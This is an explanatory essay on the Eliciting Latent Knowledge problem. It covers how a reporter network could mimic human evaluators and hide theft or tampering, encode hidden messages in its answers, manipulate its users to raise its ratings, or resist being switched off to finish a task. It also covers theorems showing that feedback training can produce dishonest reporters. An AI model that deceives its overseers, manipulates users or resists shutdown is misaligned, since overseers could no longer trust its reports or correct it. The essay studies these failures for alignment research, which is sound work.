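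- The AI can reason about what people want, and about what future people will say, at least as well as the report does.
- The people taking part are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

Under these assumptions, the AI doesn't need to know what people will want in a hundred years. It can act like a parent who saves money for a small child without knowing what the child will study. Christiano and colleagues expect it to protect people, gather resources that are useful for many purposes, and hand them over once people have decided how to use them. An AI that seeks power for itself also has to plan for later copies of itself that will use what it gains. If it can reason about that chain of copies, an equally capable AI should be able to reason about Ann's chain.

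The first two assumptions together are close to what Christiano calls strategy stealing, the idea that people with trustworthy AI can copy whatever strategy an untrustworthy one would use to gain influence. This only works if protecting people takes few resources. In an invented example, two AIs start with equal resources. The first grows by 10% a year, and the second grows by 9% because it uses some of its resources to keep people safe. After 50 years the first has about 1.6 times as much as the second. If keeping people safe cuts the second AI's growth to 5%, the gap is about tenfold, and the second AI may no longer be able to protect anybody.

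Mistakes could also build up along the chain. If each daily choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending it permanently off course, the chance of getting through ten years without such a mistake is 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 69%. The report argues that people already face this risk, because their choices today affect what kind of person will be choosing tomorrow, and that they can be as cautious with an AI as without one.

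That is a fair reply about ordinary mistakes, which nobody designs, but it is less reassuring if somebody is searching for the one experience that will steer Ann's later choices the way they want.

### Manipulation that nobody would notice

The paperclip marketer's advertisement shows the difficulty. After the viewer sees it, each day looks normal, so the daily checks find nothing. But five years later he has changed, and if the AI asks him then which future he prefers, he will choose paperclips.

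Christiano and colleagues rely on this kind of manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it, rather than trying to make the AI recognise it. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements and had no strong preference between them beforehand, so he can give equal weight to the later selves who would have resulted from each.

Suppose the marketer considered 1,000 advertisements and ran the only one that works. Each of the 1,000 resulting versions of the viewer rates two futures from 0 to 100.

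| | The version who saw the chosen advertisement | Each of the other 999 | Average of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World full of paperclips | 100 | 5 | 5.1 |
| People go on living ordinary lives | 10 | 80 | 79.9 |

Paperclips win by 100 to 10 if the AI consults only the man who will actually exist, but lose by 5.1 to 79.9 if it consults all 1,000 versions of him. The AI only has to notice that one version disagrees with nearly all the others, although the man considered them equally good people to become. It doesn't have to know how the advertisement works or that anybody meant it to manipulate him.

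The scale needs a limit. If the manipulated man could give the paperclip world a million points, he alone would raise its average to about 1,005. The AI also has to average over the right set of alternatives. If the viewer had wanted to see a certain film, he would not be indifferent between a self who saw it and one who saw something else, so he would have a reason to give the first more weight.

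Ann's own AI might manipulate her too. Earning money in a competitive economy is hard, and it might be easier to turn her into someone delighted with very little. If people rate the future they live in, the AI can raise its ratings by making them easy to please. The report's remedy is to have people in one possible future judge a different one, using the AI's predictions and honest answers about what happens there. An Ann who has not been manipulated can then see that the other Ann is pleased but has no money. This stops the AI from raising its ratings by influencing the people it is supposed to serve. One complication is that the judge may not want the same things as the people whose lives she is judging.

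### Where averaging goes wrong

To build the table, the AI has to say what the viewer would have thought if the marketer had chosen differently. This is fairly easy when the AI makes the choice itself, because it already compares the results of its possible actions, but much harder when someone else does. The AI may know that a skilled persuader is influencing the viewer without being able to list the advertisements he considered, let alone predict how each would have affected the viewer.

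Honesty does not solve this problem, because the AI may have no answer to report. Christiano and colleagues hope that whatever rough reasoning lets an AI predict the effects of a rival's plans will also let it estimate what would have happened under other plans. But they think it fairly plausible that answering such counterfactual questions will remain an open problem even after somebody solves narrow ELK.

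Several manipulators can also defeat the method if the AI varies too few of their decisions. Suppose that two marketers both want the viewer to love paperclips, and the second steps in whenever the first fails. If the AI varies only the first marketer's choice, the viewer ends up wanting paperclips in all 1,000 versions, and the average comes out for paperclips. In the Alignment Research Center discussion, Christiano said the hope was to vary everybody's decisions at once. If each marketer has 1,000 advertisements of which one works, only 1,999 of the million possible pairs contain a working advertisement. The average then comes out against paperclips again, but the AI has to answer many more counterfactual questions. Christiano did not consider it far-fetched that many manipulators would push in the same direction.

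A harder case has no manipulator. Suppose that people think clearly only in the kind of air they evolved to breathe, and that a slightly different mixture unbalances them over many years, too gradually for an outside observer to notice. If the AI considers 1,000 mixtures and only ordinary air is safe, 999 versions of Ann will agree with some mad plan and one will reject it. The split is the same as with the advertisement, but this time the AI should listen to the one version that disagrees.

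The ELK report proposes to trust the average unless there is a good argument against it, for example, that one situation is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived. This gives the right result for the air. The AI should not favour whatever would have happened if nobody had consulted it, because that may include manipulation by other people. It therefore has to recognise which changes in people's surroundings might affect their thinking, or change things slowly enough that a mistake does little harm. The researchers see this more as a general danger of rapid technological change than as a problem of making AI trustworthy, though the procedure will still fail if the AI gets it wrong.

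Averaging can also remove good influences. If a friend's excellent argument changes the mind of one version of Ann, that version's new opinion will count for as little as the paperclip lover's. Ann can prevent this if she knows in advance that she wants to hear her friend's arguments. In the same discussion, Christiano listed some options for people who can't tell help from manipulation. They could think separately until they are wise enough to judge each other, deal only with people they trust, or commit early to not using powerful AI advisers. All of these options restrict the conversations that usually make people wiser.

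### Concepts that people don't have yet

Physical dangers are a weaker reason to want a more ambitious reporter than they first seem. A person who has never heard of radiation can't ask whether a glowing rock is radioactive, but she can ask whether she will be ill in ten years if she keeps it by her bed. The question is narrow, and a reporter attached to a good enough predictor can answer it without explaining radiation. People can protect themselves from many dangers they don't understand by asking about effects they would recognize.

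This doesn't work when people would need a new concept to see the effect as a loss. In 1763, nobody knew that the stone called jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose somebody at the time kept a lump of jadeite in a vault, and later generations would discover that jadeite, but not nephrite, was extremely valuable to them. An AI plans to turn the lump into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade will still be there, the narrow answer is yes. That answer is true in the only terms he has, but it leaves him unaware of the loss.

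He could do better by asking whether anything will happen to the stone. But it might not be clear whether the change in the jade is something a narrow reporter must not hide, like the replacement of the chair, or a detail it may treat as noise.

The delegation procedure offers another defence. A later Ann who knew about jadeite would object to losing it, so an AI that predicted her objection would leave the stone alone. However, Christiano and colleagues don't expect any AI to predict the thoughts of distant generations in detail. The AI would instead have to follow a general rule of avoiding changes that nobody can undo, which is difficult to apply while carrying out ambitious plans.

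A reporter could instead warn people when an answer leaves out something they don't understand. For example, it could check the answer against several ways people might later refine their concepts. Suppose there are ten plausible refinements. If "the diamond is in the vault" is true under all ten, the reporter answers yes. If "the jade is in the vault" is true under five and false under five, it answers yes but adds that the answer depends on a distinction people haven't yet made.

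People would then know that they were missing something, but they would still have to decide whether to allow the plan. As AI systems became more capable, the warning would appear more often. If people ignored it, they would give up control over the plans they understood least. But if they rejected every plan with a warning, the AI might be able to do little more than human experts could do on their own.

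Letting the reporter adopt the refined concepts on its own would not help either. If it began to use "jade" to mean only jadeite, it would say that the jade was gone, and the owner, seeing the green stone in front of him, would conclude that the reporter was broken.

In scientific discovery, narrow answers fall furthest short of what people want from an oracle. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks to predict living systems, but people know only that these networks predict well. A narrow reporter could report that a new drug will cure a patient, but it could not explain why if the explanation needs ideas that nobody has had yet.

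The proposal does not depend on such explanations, because it leaves people to develop new concepts over time, with whatever tools they choose to build. Narrow answers may therefore be enough to protect people while they learn, if the AI can also deal with manipulation and irreversible loss. Anyone who wants the AI to pass on everything it has discovered will need more than narrow answers.

### Answers that are true under some reading

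All of this assumes the reporter uses "diamond" and "safe" as people do. An objection from mathematical logic is that training might not produce such a reporter, even if trainers could guarantee that it never altered what it translated.

In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which gives each word something to refer to. Logicians call an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true a model of those sentences, and they call this kind of truth model-theoretic truth. It is easy to achieve, because almost any consistent set of sentences can be made true if one is free to choose what the words refer to. For example, "The diamond is in the vault" is true if "diamond" refers to eggs and there are eggs in the vault.

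A translating reporter links words to parts of the predictor's internal state. Its trainers reward it when its answers match theirs, so they also reward any contrived set of links that makes their answers true. Speakers of a foreign language can correct a learner who misunderstands them, but the predictor provides no such correction to the reporter.

Some invented numbers show how easily this could happen. Suppose the predictor has a million internal units, each either on or off in any scene, and the trainers label 15 scenes according to whether the diamond is present. A unit that switches at random has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching all 15 labels, so about 30 irrelevant units would match them all. With 40 scenes, a single unit would almost never match by luck, but the reporter can also combine units. There are about 170 million billion ways to choose three units. If the reporter answers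 "diamond" whenever an odd number of the three are on, about 150,000 of these combinations would still match all 40 labels.

More scenes would eliminate most of these, and a preference for simple links would help against larger combinations. Both measures could still fail against a reporter that predicts what the trainers would say in any scene, then constructs an interpretation that makes their answer true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language has such an interpretation, and logicians have general methods for constructing one. His theorem doesn't guarantee that the interpretation will fit inside a finite network, but a large network has plenty of material for interpreting a few sentences about a vault.

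If asked about a stolen diamond, this reporter would behave like a human simulator, but it could still produce a "translation" under which its answer was true. Requiring a translation would therefore not have ruled out this reporter.

It would clearly have failed by the standard of Christiano and colleagues, because the predictor had worked out that the diamond was gone. The objection therefore shows that asking plain questions is not enough to get narrow answers, since the words in the answer can still have the wrong meaning. It doesn't show that narrow answers would be too little if people could get them.

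One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the work of specialists in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the internal parts of a network do. They would explain selected parts of the predictor, large and small, and the reporter would learn to explain the rest. They could also follow the predictor through its training and record when each internal concept first appeared. That history might settle what the concept means, much as "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name.

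This would encourage the reporter to use the predictor's structure, though it would also learn any mistakes the specialists made consistently. Researchers have begun to try interpretability methods on simpler secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe a secret word without saying it, then tested ways of extracting the word.

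## Why feedback alone cannot guarantee honesty

Feedback can steer a reporter only where people can tell which answer is right, and the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in those cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore spent much of the ELK report looking for better feedback, and then for penalties that would separate the two reporters without better feedback. They found a possible counterexample to every method they tried. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a more general result about training that cannot distinguish systems that perform equally well.

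Christiano and colleagues make the counterexamples precise by modeling the predictor as a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. One variable might be the voltage on a wire, and another whether the diamond is in the room. Given the camera's recording and the planned actions, the predictor computes probabilities for all the other variables. In this simplified picture, people also have a Bayes net. The direct translator converts the predictor's values into values for the human net, while the human simulator copies over only the video and the actions.

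Real networks are much messier, but a method meant to work in the worst case has to work on a tidy predictor too.

### Better labels

One improvement is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool someone watching, and then label the scene himself.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. The viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. Unlike the direct translator, a reporter that imitates this viewer gets the scene wrong.

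But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more careful viewer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels about as well as the direct translator does. It would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows, because the operator knew where to look but had no concepts that the viewer lacked.

AI assistants could teach the operator new concepts. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to train such assistants safely, including having AIs debate each other and repeatedly splitting hard questions into parts small enough for people to judge. They assume for the sake of argument that these schemes work, but object to the resources they would require. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal values in small steps to reduce its errors. Gradient descent may acquire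 some knowledge with far fewer resources than anything resembling science would need. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

A solution to ELK must not use much more computation than the ordinary predictor. Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of computation to train, and teaching people everything it knows would take 1,000. People taught within the limit will understand only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter that imitates them will get every label right but fail when an attack depends on what they don't understand.

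People might avoid this effort by adopting the predictor's knowledge directly. Imitative generalization, a proposal for doing this, searches through possible changes to people's picture of the world for the one that would help them predict best. Ideally, it would add a theory of transistors and leave people's concepts of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the picture that predicts best contains neither diamonds nor robbers, and people who adopted it would no longer know how to label the scenes.

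### Ontology mismatch

An ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's terms do not correspond to human concepts. The standard example is a model that represents only atoms and empty space, while people think about solid objects. A model's terms can also be broader than human concepts. For example, it might forecast events from general laws about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes.

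Christiano and colleagues find the example of atoms useful to think about, but they don't think such a deep mismatch about physics is very likely. They worry most about internal workings that people might not recognise as concepts at all, and that are neither more detailed nor more abstract than human thought. They note that researchers can already recognise some structures inside large language models but not many others.

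The question about the diamond can still be meaningful despite a mismatch. If aliens simulating our universe gave us the program, a computer that could run it, and software to turn its output into video, we could watch it run and look for the part that corresponds to a chair. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we found that part, the match might be obvious.

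Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with this hope, because they wanted to say exactly how people would recognise the right match in any model. Without such an account, people still have only a model that predicts well, some labelled scenes, and a search that may find a human simulator.

### Penalties on the reporter

The alternative is to look at how the reporter arrives at its answers. Training would then minimise

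errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters match all the labels, training should prefer the one with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity may favor a direct translator over a human simulator only when the predictor is small. The simulator has to contain a description of how people reason, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe. With a small predictor, the dictionary might take 2 million bits, so the penalty would favor the translator. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as fields and a question is about people in a room, the dictionary might take 50 million bits. The simulator would still take 10 million, because its size depends only on the human model, so the penalty would favor the simulator.

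A penalty on running time is more promising. The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the simulator has to work out an answer from the video. The simulator's penalty is large only if the training questions require difficult reasoning. Some questions are too hard to help, such as those that require decrypting a message, because neither reporter could answer them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of questions that gave the translator a lasting advantage, and left this for further research.

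*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it waits for. The predictor infers that a robber has taken the diamond before it infers whether the theft will leave a visible clue. A translator can answer after the first step, but a simulator normally has to wait for the second.

A careful robber reverses the order by tampering with the camera first, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor can compute that viewers will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he takes it. A reporter that stops at this point and answers "safe" receives a smaller penalty than an honest reporter.

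Another difference is that a translator works with only one predictor, while a simulator works with many because it needs only the video and the actions. Training could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a dishonest reporter could memorise what its own predictor looks like, simulate a person when it recognises that predictor, and give nonsense answers with any other. Memorising would be easy if the predictor had a short description, like a model of physics in which a vast number of atoms obey the same few laws.

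The last penalty is for inconsistency between scenes. Suppose two scenes involve nearly identical actions, but the tampering is visible in only one of them. If a reporter answers that tampering occurred in that scene but not in the other, it is probably simulating a person. To avoid the penalty, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across many scenes without knowing which ones people will compare. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, and that with a large enough predictor it might be easier than translation. They called this argument far from watertight.

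These counterexamples describe predictors that could exist, but nobody has shown that real predictors work this way. They rule out the penalties only under the report's worst-case standard.

### The prize and the odds

By the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that the problem contained a fundamental difficulty. Several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and the remaining obstacles might have been technical. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the whole picture.

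The prize competition in early 2022 was a chance to find approaches that he and his co-authors had missed. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that 197 proposals earned 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal could win by surviving every counterexample the center had already listed, so winning a prize did not mean solving ELK. The main families of proposals covered about 90% of submissions, and the center presented a counterexample to each family. Most submissions resembled ideas it had already considered.

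Many entrants wanted to reward informative answers by favouring reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If a diamond is safe in one scene and stolen in another that looks identical, a translator gives different answers, while a human simulator gives the same answer both times. But a simulator can also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose which situation to describe, among those that fit the video.

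A stronger version rewards answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then hide messages in its choice of words. Trainers might prevent this by allowing only short, consistent answers, but the reporter could still encode messages in its answers about facts that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions would stop this particular trick. But in any scene where tampering is plausible, the reporter could use the many other details that the video leaves open, including whether any tampering occurred.

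Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change little when the world changes little. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and a viewer can't see it happen. The theft hardly differs from one attempt to the next, but a human simulator suddenly switches its answer from "stolen" to "safe". However, small changes in the world are hard to measure. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly but greatly changes what that state represents, so an honest reporter would have to change its answers abruptly.

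Other entrants proposed limiting how much of the predictor a reporter could see, or compressing the predictor's state until the reporter could no longer tell what a person would believe. But a person's belief may depend on less information than the truth does. A compressor could also simulate the person and keep only the resulting answers. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether this kind of compression was computationally feasible, and thought the best compressor in practice would probably translate the predictor's knowledge in some places and simulate a person in others.

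Several people suggested training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. The earliest predictor might be so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will remain honest. The center replied that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of predicting. An honest reporter would then have to learn to translate that as well, and a simulator for the new part might be easier to learn.

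One entry proposed that the predictor should hand some of its work to an AI that reasons like a person. To do this, the predictor would have to describe the situation in human terms. This would encourage honest descriptions if they got useful work done. But the predictor might get more work done by inventing a situation. For example, it could describe a room with a computer running exactly the calculation it needed, and include the claim that everything depended on the result.

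### Where the Alignment Research Center went next

Later in 2022, the center began to look for the reasons behind a model's predictions. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano published in November, returns to the problem of distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. Normally the camera shows a diamond at 7:05 and again at 7:06 because the diamond is still there. If researchers could identify this reason inside the predictor, they could check whether it also accounted for a new prediction. If it didn't, they would know something was wrong, even without knowing what had replaced the usual reason.

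The Alignment Research Center tried the idea on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. It looked for gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, by searching for the reason behind correlations in a model's output.

This approach needs an exact definition of an explanation, and much of the Alignment Research Center's later work has gone into finding one. For a time, the center described its focus as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification (proving that a program behaves as intended). By 2024, it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report, according to its paper *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

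In 2025 the center adopted a more specific aim, explained in *Competing with sampling*, of estimating quantities such as a network's failure rate from the network's structure. Developers usually find out how a network behaves by running it on many inputs, but this rarely reveals rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. The center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a method based on structure can do at least as well as random sampling on any quantity that sampling can estimate.

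The results so far are for small systems. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described tests on language models with one to four layers. Methods that looked inside the models beat simple random sampling, but more sophisticated methods that only ran the models did even better. The team then turned to simpler networks with random internal values. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest to improve its estimates for these networks.

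Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to explain what powerful networks do in training, use the explanations to predict what the networks will do elsewhere, and then train against the predicted failures. For example, an explanation might reveal that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives about a 10% chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. His 50% estimate in 2021 was for a different question, whether a solution exists at all.

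On its home page, the Alignment Research Center still refers readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda and research method. The center now presents formal explanations of neural networks as the most promising way to pursue that agenda.

### Honesty in a causal diagram

The builder-breaker game can show that one method fails, but it can't easily show that a whole class of methods must fail. Friedl and colleagues show this for feedback-based methods using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets that also contain decisions and rewards. Circles represent facts about the world, squares represent decisions, and diamonds represent rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what information the decision-maker has.

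In the diagram for the weather reporter, arrows run from the sunshine, Y, to the measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, which sunshine affects. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the answer, D. The reward, U, depends on the answer and on what the trainers can observe. No arrow runs from Y to U, because nobody has measured the sunshine.

A change in circumstances, written σ, alters how some of the facts behave. For example, the reports might start coming from a hotter country. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule Γ that takes each σ and returns a policy, a way of choosing answers based on observations. The agent is robustly capable if, under every σ, the policy it returns earns the highest possible expected reward.

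Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the trainers check answers about wind against another station. A robustly capable weather reporter that learns of the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from its other measurements. A system that kept repeating the gauge's reading would lose reward, so it would not be robustly capable, even if it had done well before the fault.

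Theorem 4.1 says that such an agent's honest answers are also the true ones if its observations settle the question. The proof starts from an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors. They showed that an agent can do well under every change of circumstances only if it has learned how the facts affect one another. Let δ be the most reward the agent ever loses compared with the best policy. Its own probabilities, P_A, then differ from the true ones, P*, by at most a constant C times δ:

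|P_A(Y = y | o) − P*(Y = y | o)| ≤ Cδ

If the observations o determine the answer, P* assigns the true answer a probability of 1, so the agent assigns it at least 1 − Cδ. If that bound is more than one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess. For example, if C were 10, any δ below 0.05 would be small enough.

This seems to offer a way to train for honesty, because trainers who reward true answers also reward honest ones. It works even when the observations don't settle the question, as with the referee whose every call is checked on video. But it requires trainers who can tell which answers are true.

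### When evaluators make predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram. E is the answer the evaluator considers correct, and the agent earns 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator. This is a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a program.

The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if the agent, given its observations, would guess one value for the truth and another for the evaluator's answer:

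argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o)

Here argmax_y means the value of y with the highest probability. According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The agent is rewarded for matching E, so the best policy is to give the most probable value of E. In at least one case, this differs from the most probable value of Y. A robustly capable agent knows the most probable value of Y, so its answer in that case is not its own best guess.

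Suppose evaluators label 10,000 vault scenes and get 200 wrong. An honest reporter that understands every scene matches 9,800 labels. The score of a reporter that imitates the evaluators depends on how predictable their errors are. In the table, which uses invented numbers, some scenes contain a mirror that can mislead people about where the diamond is. The imitating reporter can see the mirror but can't tell which mirror scenes people will get wrong.

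| Where the 200 wrong labels fall | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 scenes with a mirror | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| 200 of 250 scenes with a mirror | 9,800 | 9,950 |
| 200 of 500 scenes with a mirror | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Anywhere, at random | 9,800 | 9,800 |

In the first row, the honest reporter loses 2% and the simulator loses nothing. In the second, the simulator gives the wrong answer in all 250 mirror scenes. It matches the 200 wrong labels but misses the 50 right ones, and still does better than the honest reporter. In the third row, people judge most mirror scenes correctly, so even a reporter trained to match their labels does best by telling the truth. The theorem applies only to the first two rows. Careless slips do much less harm than a mistake people make most of the time in a recognisable kind of scene.

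Reducing the error rate does not remove the problem. If evaluators made only two predictable mistakes in 10,000 labels, the simulator would still get the best possible score. But the honest reporter would score only 0.02% lower, and training might well stop before such a small difference mattered. Theorem 5.1 concerns agents that earn the maximum reward, which real training often does not reach.

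For their theorem, Friedl and colleagues also assume, perhaps too generously, that evaluators have an accurate picture of how the world works and lack only some observations. Evaluators who hold false beliefs as well would probably make more mistakes that a capable system could learn to predict.

### When evaluators make no mistakes

If trainers remove every difficult scene so that all the labels are correct, an honest agent and a simulator get the same perfect score.

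Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with computer code. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. Later the agent has to judge code in which somebody has hidden faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Its training fits two goals equally well:

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

An agent with the goal U reports whether the code works, while one with the goal Ũ reports what the engineer would conclude. On the labelled code, both do best by giving the same answers. On the later code, the agent with the goal Ũ will call faulty programs correct because it accurately predicts that the engineer would miss the faults. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new circumstances but pursues the wrong goal.

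Theorem 5.2 states the general result for an evaluator that makes no mistakes in S, the circumstances available for training, but makes some in other circumstances. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Economists have ways of getting honest answers from people whose goals are already fixed. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works only if the winner gets the object each time. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK asks for a system that stays honest in use, when nobody is rewarding its answers. Training therefore has to give the system the right goal, and more than one goal is compatible with correct labels in S.

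### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. That assumption is already close to the conclusion. The proof also shows that a simulator is always among the agents that do perfectly in training, so developers can't rule it out from its scores.

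In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly, for any training that uses feedback and depends only on behaviour. The broader claim follows if such training does not favour some agents over others that behave identically in S. But gradient descent may favour some of them even if nobody designed it to. For example, it might tend to find simpler solutions, and the honest one might be simpler. If developers had good evidence of this, their training would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply, even though all their feedback was about behaviour.

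Developers can also introduce a preference deliberately. The penalties in the ELK report attempt this, as does the Alignment Research Center's plan to train against failures that an explanation predicts. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. Theorem 5.2 does not rule out any of these methods. The penalties have failed against separate counterexamples, but each counterexample depends on a particular kind of predictor, and no proof rules out every method that looks inside the model.

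A penalty could even overcome predictable errors in the labels. If the honest reporter disagrees with 2% of the labels and the simulator matches them all, training will still select the honest reporter as long as the simulator's penalty is more than 0.02 larger. This would not contradict Theorem 5.1, because the honest reporter would not have the highest score on the labels. Developers would have to accept the lower score and have good reason to think the penalty favored honesty.

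Better evaluators would also help. Theorem 5.2 applies only if the evaluator makes mistakes in some circumstances outside training, and those circumstances become rarer as people get better at checking answers. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. This removes ontology mismatch, so the setting is easier than the one in the ELK report. The negative result still extends to the harder setting, because a method that guaranteed honesty for every model would have to guarantee it for models that share our concepts. The encouraging result, Theorem 4.1, does not extend in the same way, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded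 to the question.

Theorem 5.2 shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is. The theorem would hold whether half of all training runs produced a simulator or only one in a million did. Christiano and his co-authors would reject a method because of a single conceivable failure. A developer deciding whether to rely on a particular system would also want to know how often such failures happen. That depends on how real networks generalise from the questions people can check to the ones they can't.

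## Whether a question-answering system stays free of goals

An honest oracle must also avoid choosing its answers for their effects, and researchers disagree about whether a very capable system could do this.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They saw no strong reason to expect AI to stop at human ability, and making a more capable system safe in general had proved harder than expected. Controlling an oracle seemed a narrower problem, but they still found considerable challenges. Keeping an oracle on an isolated computer may stop it from acting directly, but its answers have to leave the computer to be useful.

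### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed a possible recipient of donations, the Singularity Institute, which worked on giving advanced AI safe goals. He complained that its discussions treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, whose aims people would have to hold in check. He proposed building a tool instead, modeled on Google Maps.

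As Karnofsky describes them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating from data which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report.

Karnofsky thought that almost all software allowed this. Watson, the program that competed on *Jeopardy!*, could simply display its top candidate answers with their scores. He saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone deliberately, though it could misread a question and rank the wrong answer first.

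He also considered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and note in its report if more data would help. People might later let it run certain kinds of searches without asking, once they had seen those searches work as intended.

Critics made three claims against this proposal, and each could be true without the other two. The first is that a system cannot answer hard questions well without choosing what to compute. The second is that people will turn oracles into agents, whatever the designers intended. The third is that scoring a system's answers can reward it for influencing events.

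### Choosing what to compute

Karnofsky's tool compares possible actions and reports the best, but a hard question has too many possible answers for any program to compare them all. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and researchers took about thirty years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any of them. They did it by finding structure in the problem and writing programs that used it. An oracle that answered new questions of this difficulty would have to decide which ideas to pursue, when to abandon them and what programs to write.

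A good oracle must contain a search of some kind, but this doesn't show that the search has aims concerning the outside world. Its decisions about what to examine look like agency because they serve an end. A chess engine also decides which lines of play to examine, millions of times in a game, and those decisions affect the world outside the computer only through the move it finally makes.

The claim becomes more serious when better answers depend on outside resources. Suppose an oracle may rent extra computers while it works on a question. Renting them is an action, and training that rewards better answers will also reward renting more. It could also reward keeping people from switching the computers off before the work is finished. Developers can prevent this by fixing the data and computing time in advance, but they will get worse answers to questions that need an experiment or a longer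 calculation.

Reporting also involves choices. The full explanation of a chess program's recommended move is a tree of millions of positions that nobody could read, so the program has to select what to tell the user. Developers need some measure of a good explanation, and they might score it on whether the listener ends up with accurate beliefs. But suppose a patient asks a program scored this way how long he has to live, and a gloomy report leads him to refuse treatment and die. The report would get a perfect score because his belief was accurate. This problem comes from the scoring, and it could arise even if the program had no more freedom to act than Google Maps has.

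### Turning an oracle into an agent

A short program can turn an oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim, carrying out the answer and reporting the result back. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described a similar habit of giving programs the power to act, with as little human input as possible, once they answered a question reliably. The administrator had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and still ran into surprises.

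People have good reasons to let a system act on its answers without human approval. A car's stability control would be useless if it displayed a suggestion and waited for the driver to approve it. Suppose two trading firms use equally good oracles, but one has a person spend a minute checking each trade. If prices move within seconds, that firm will lose money to the other until it drops the check or leaves the market.

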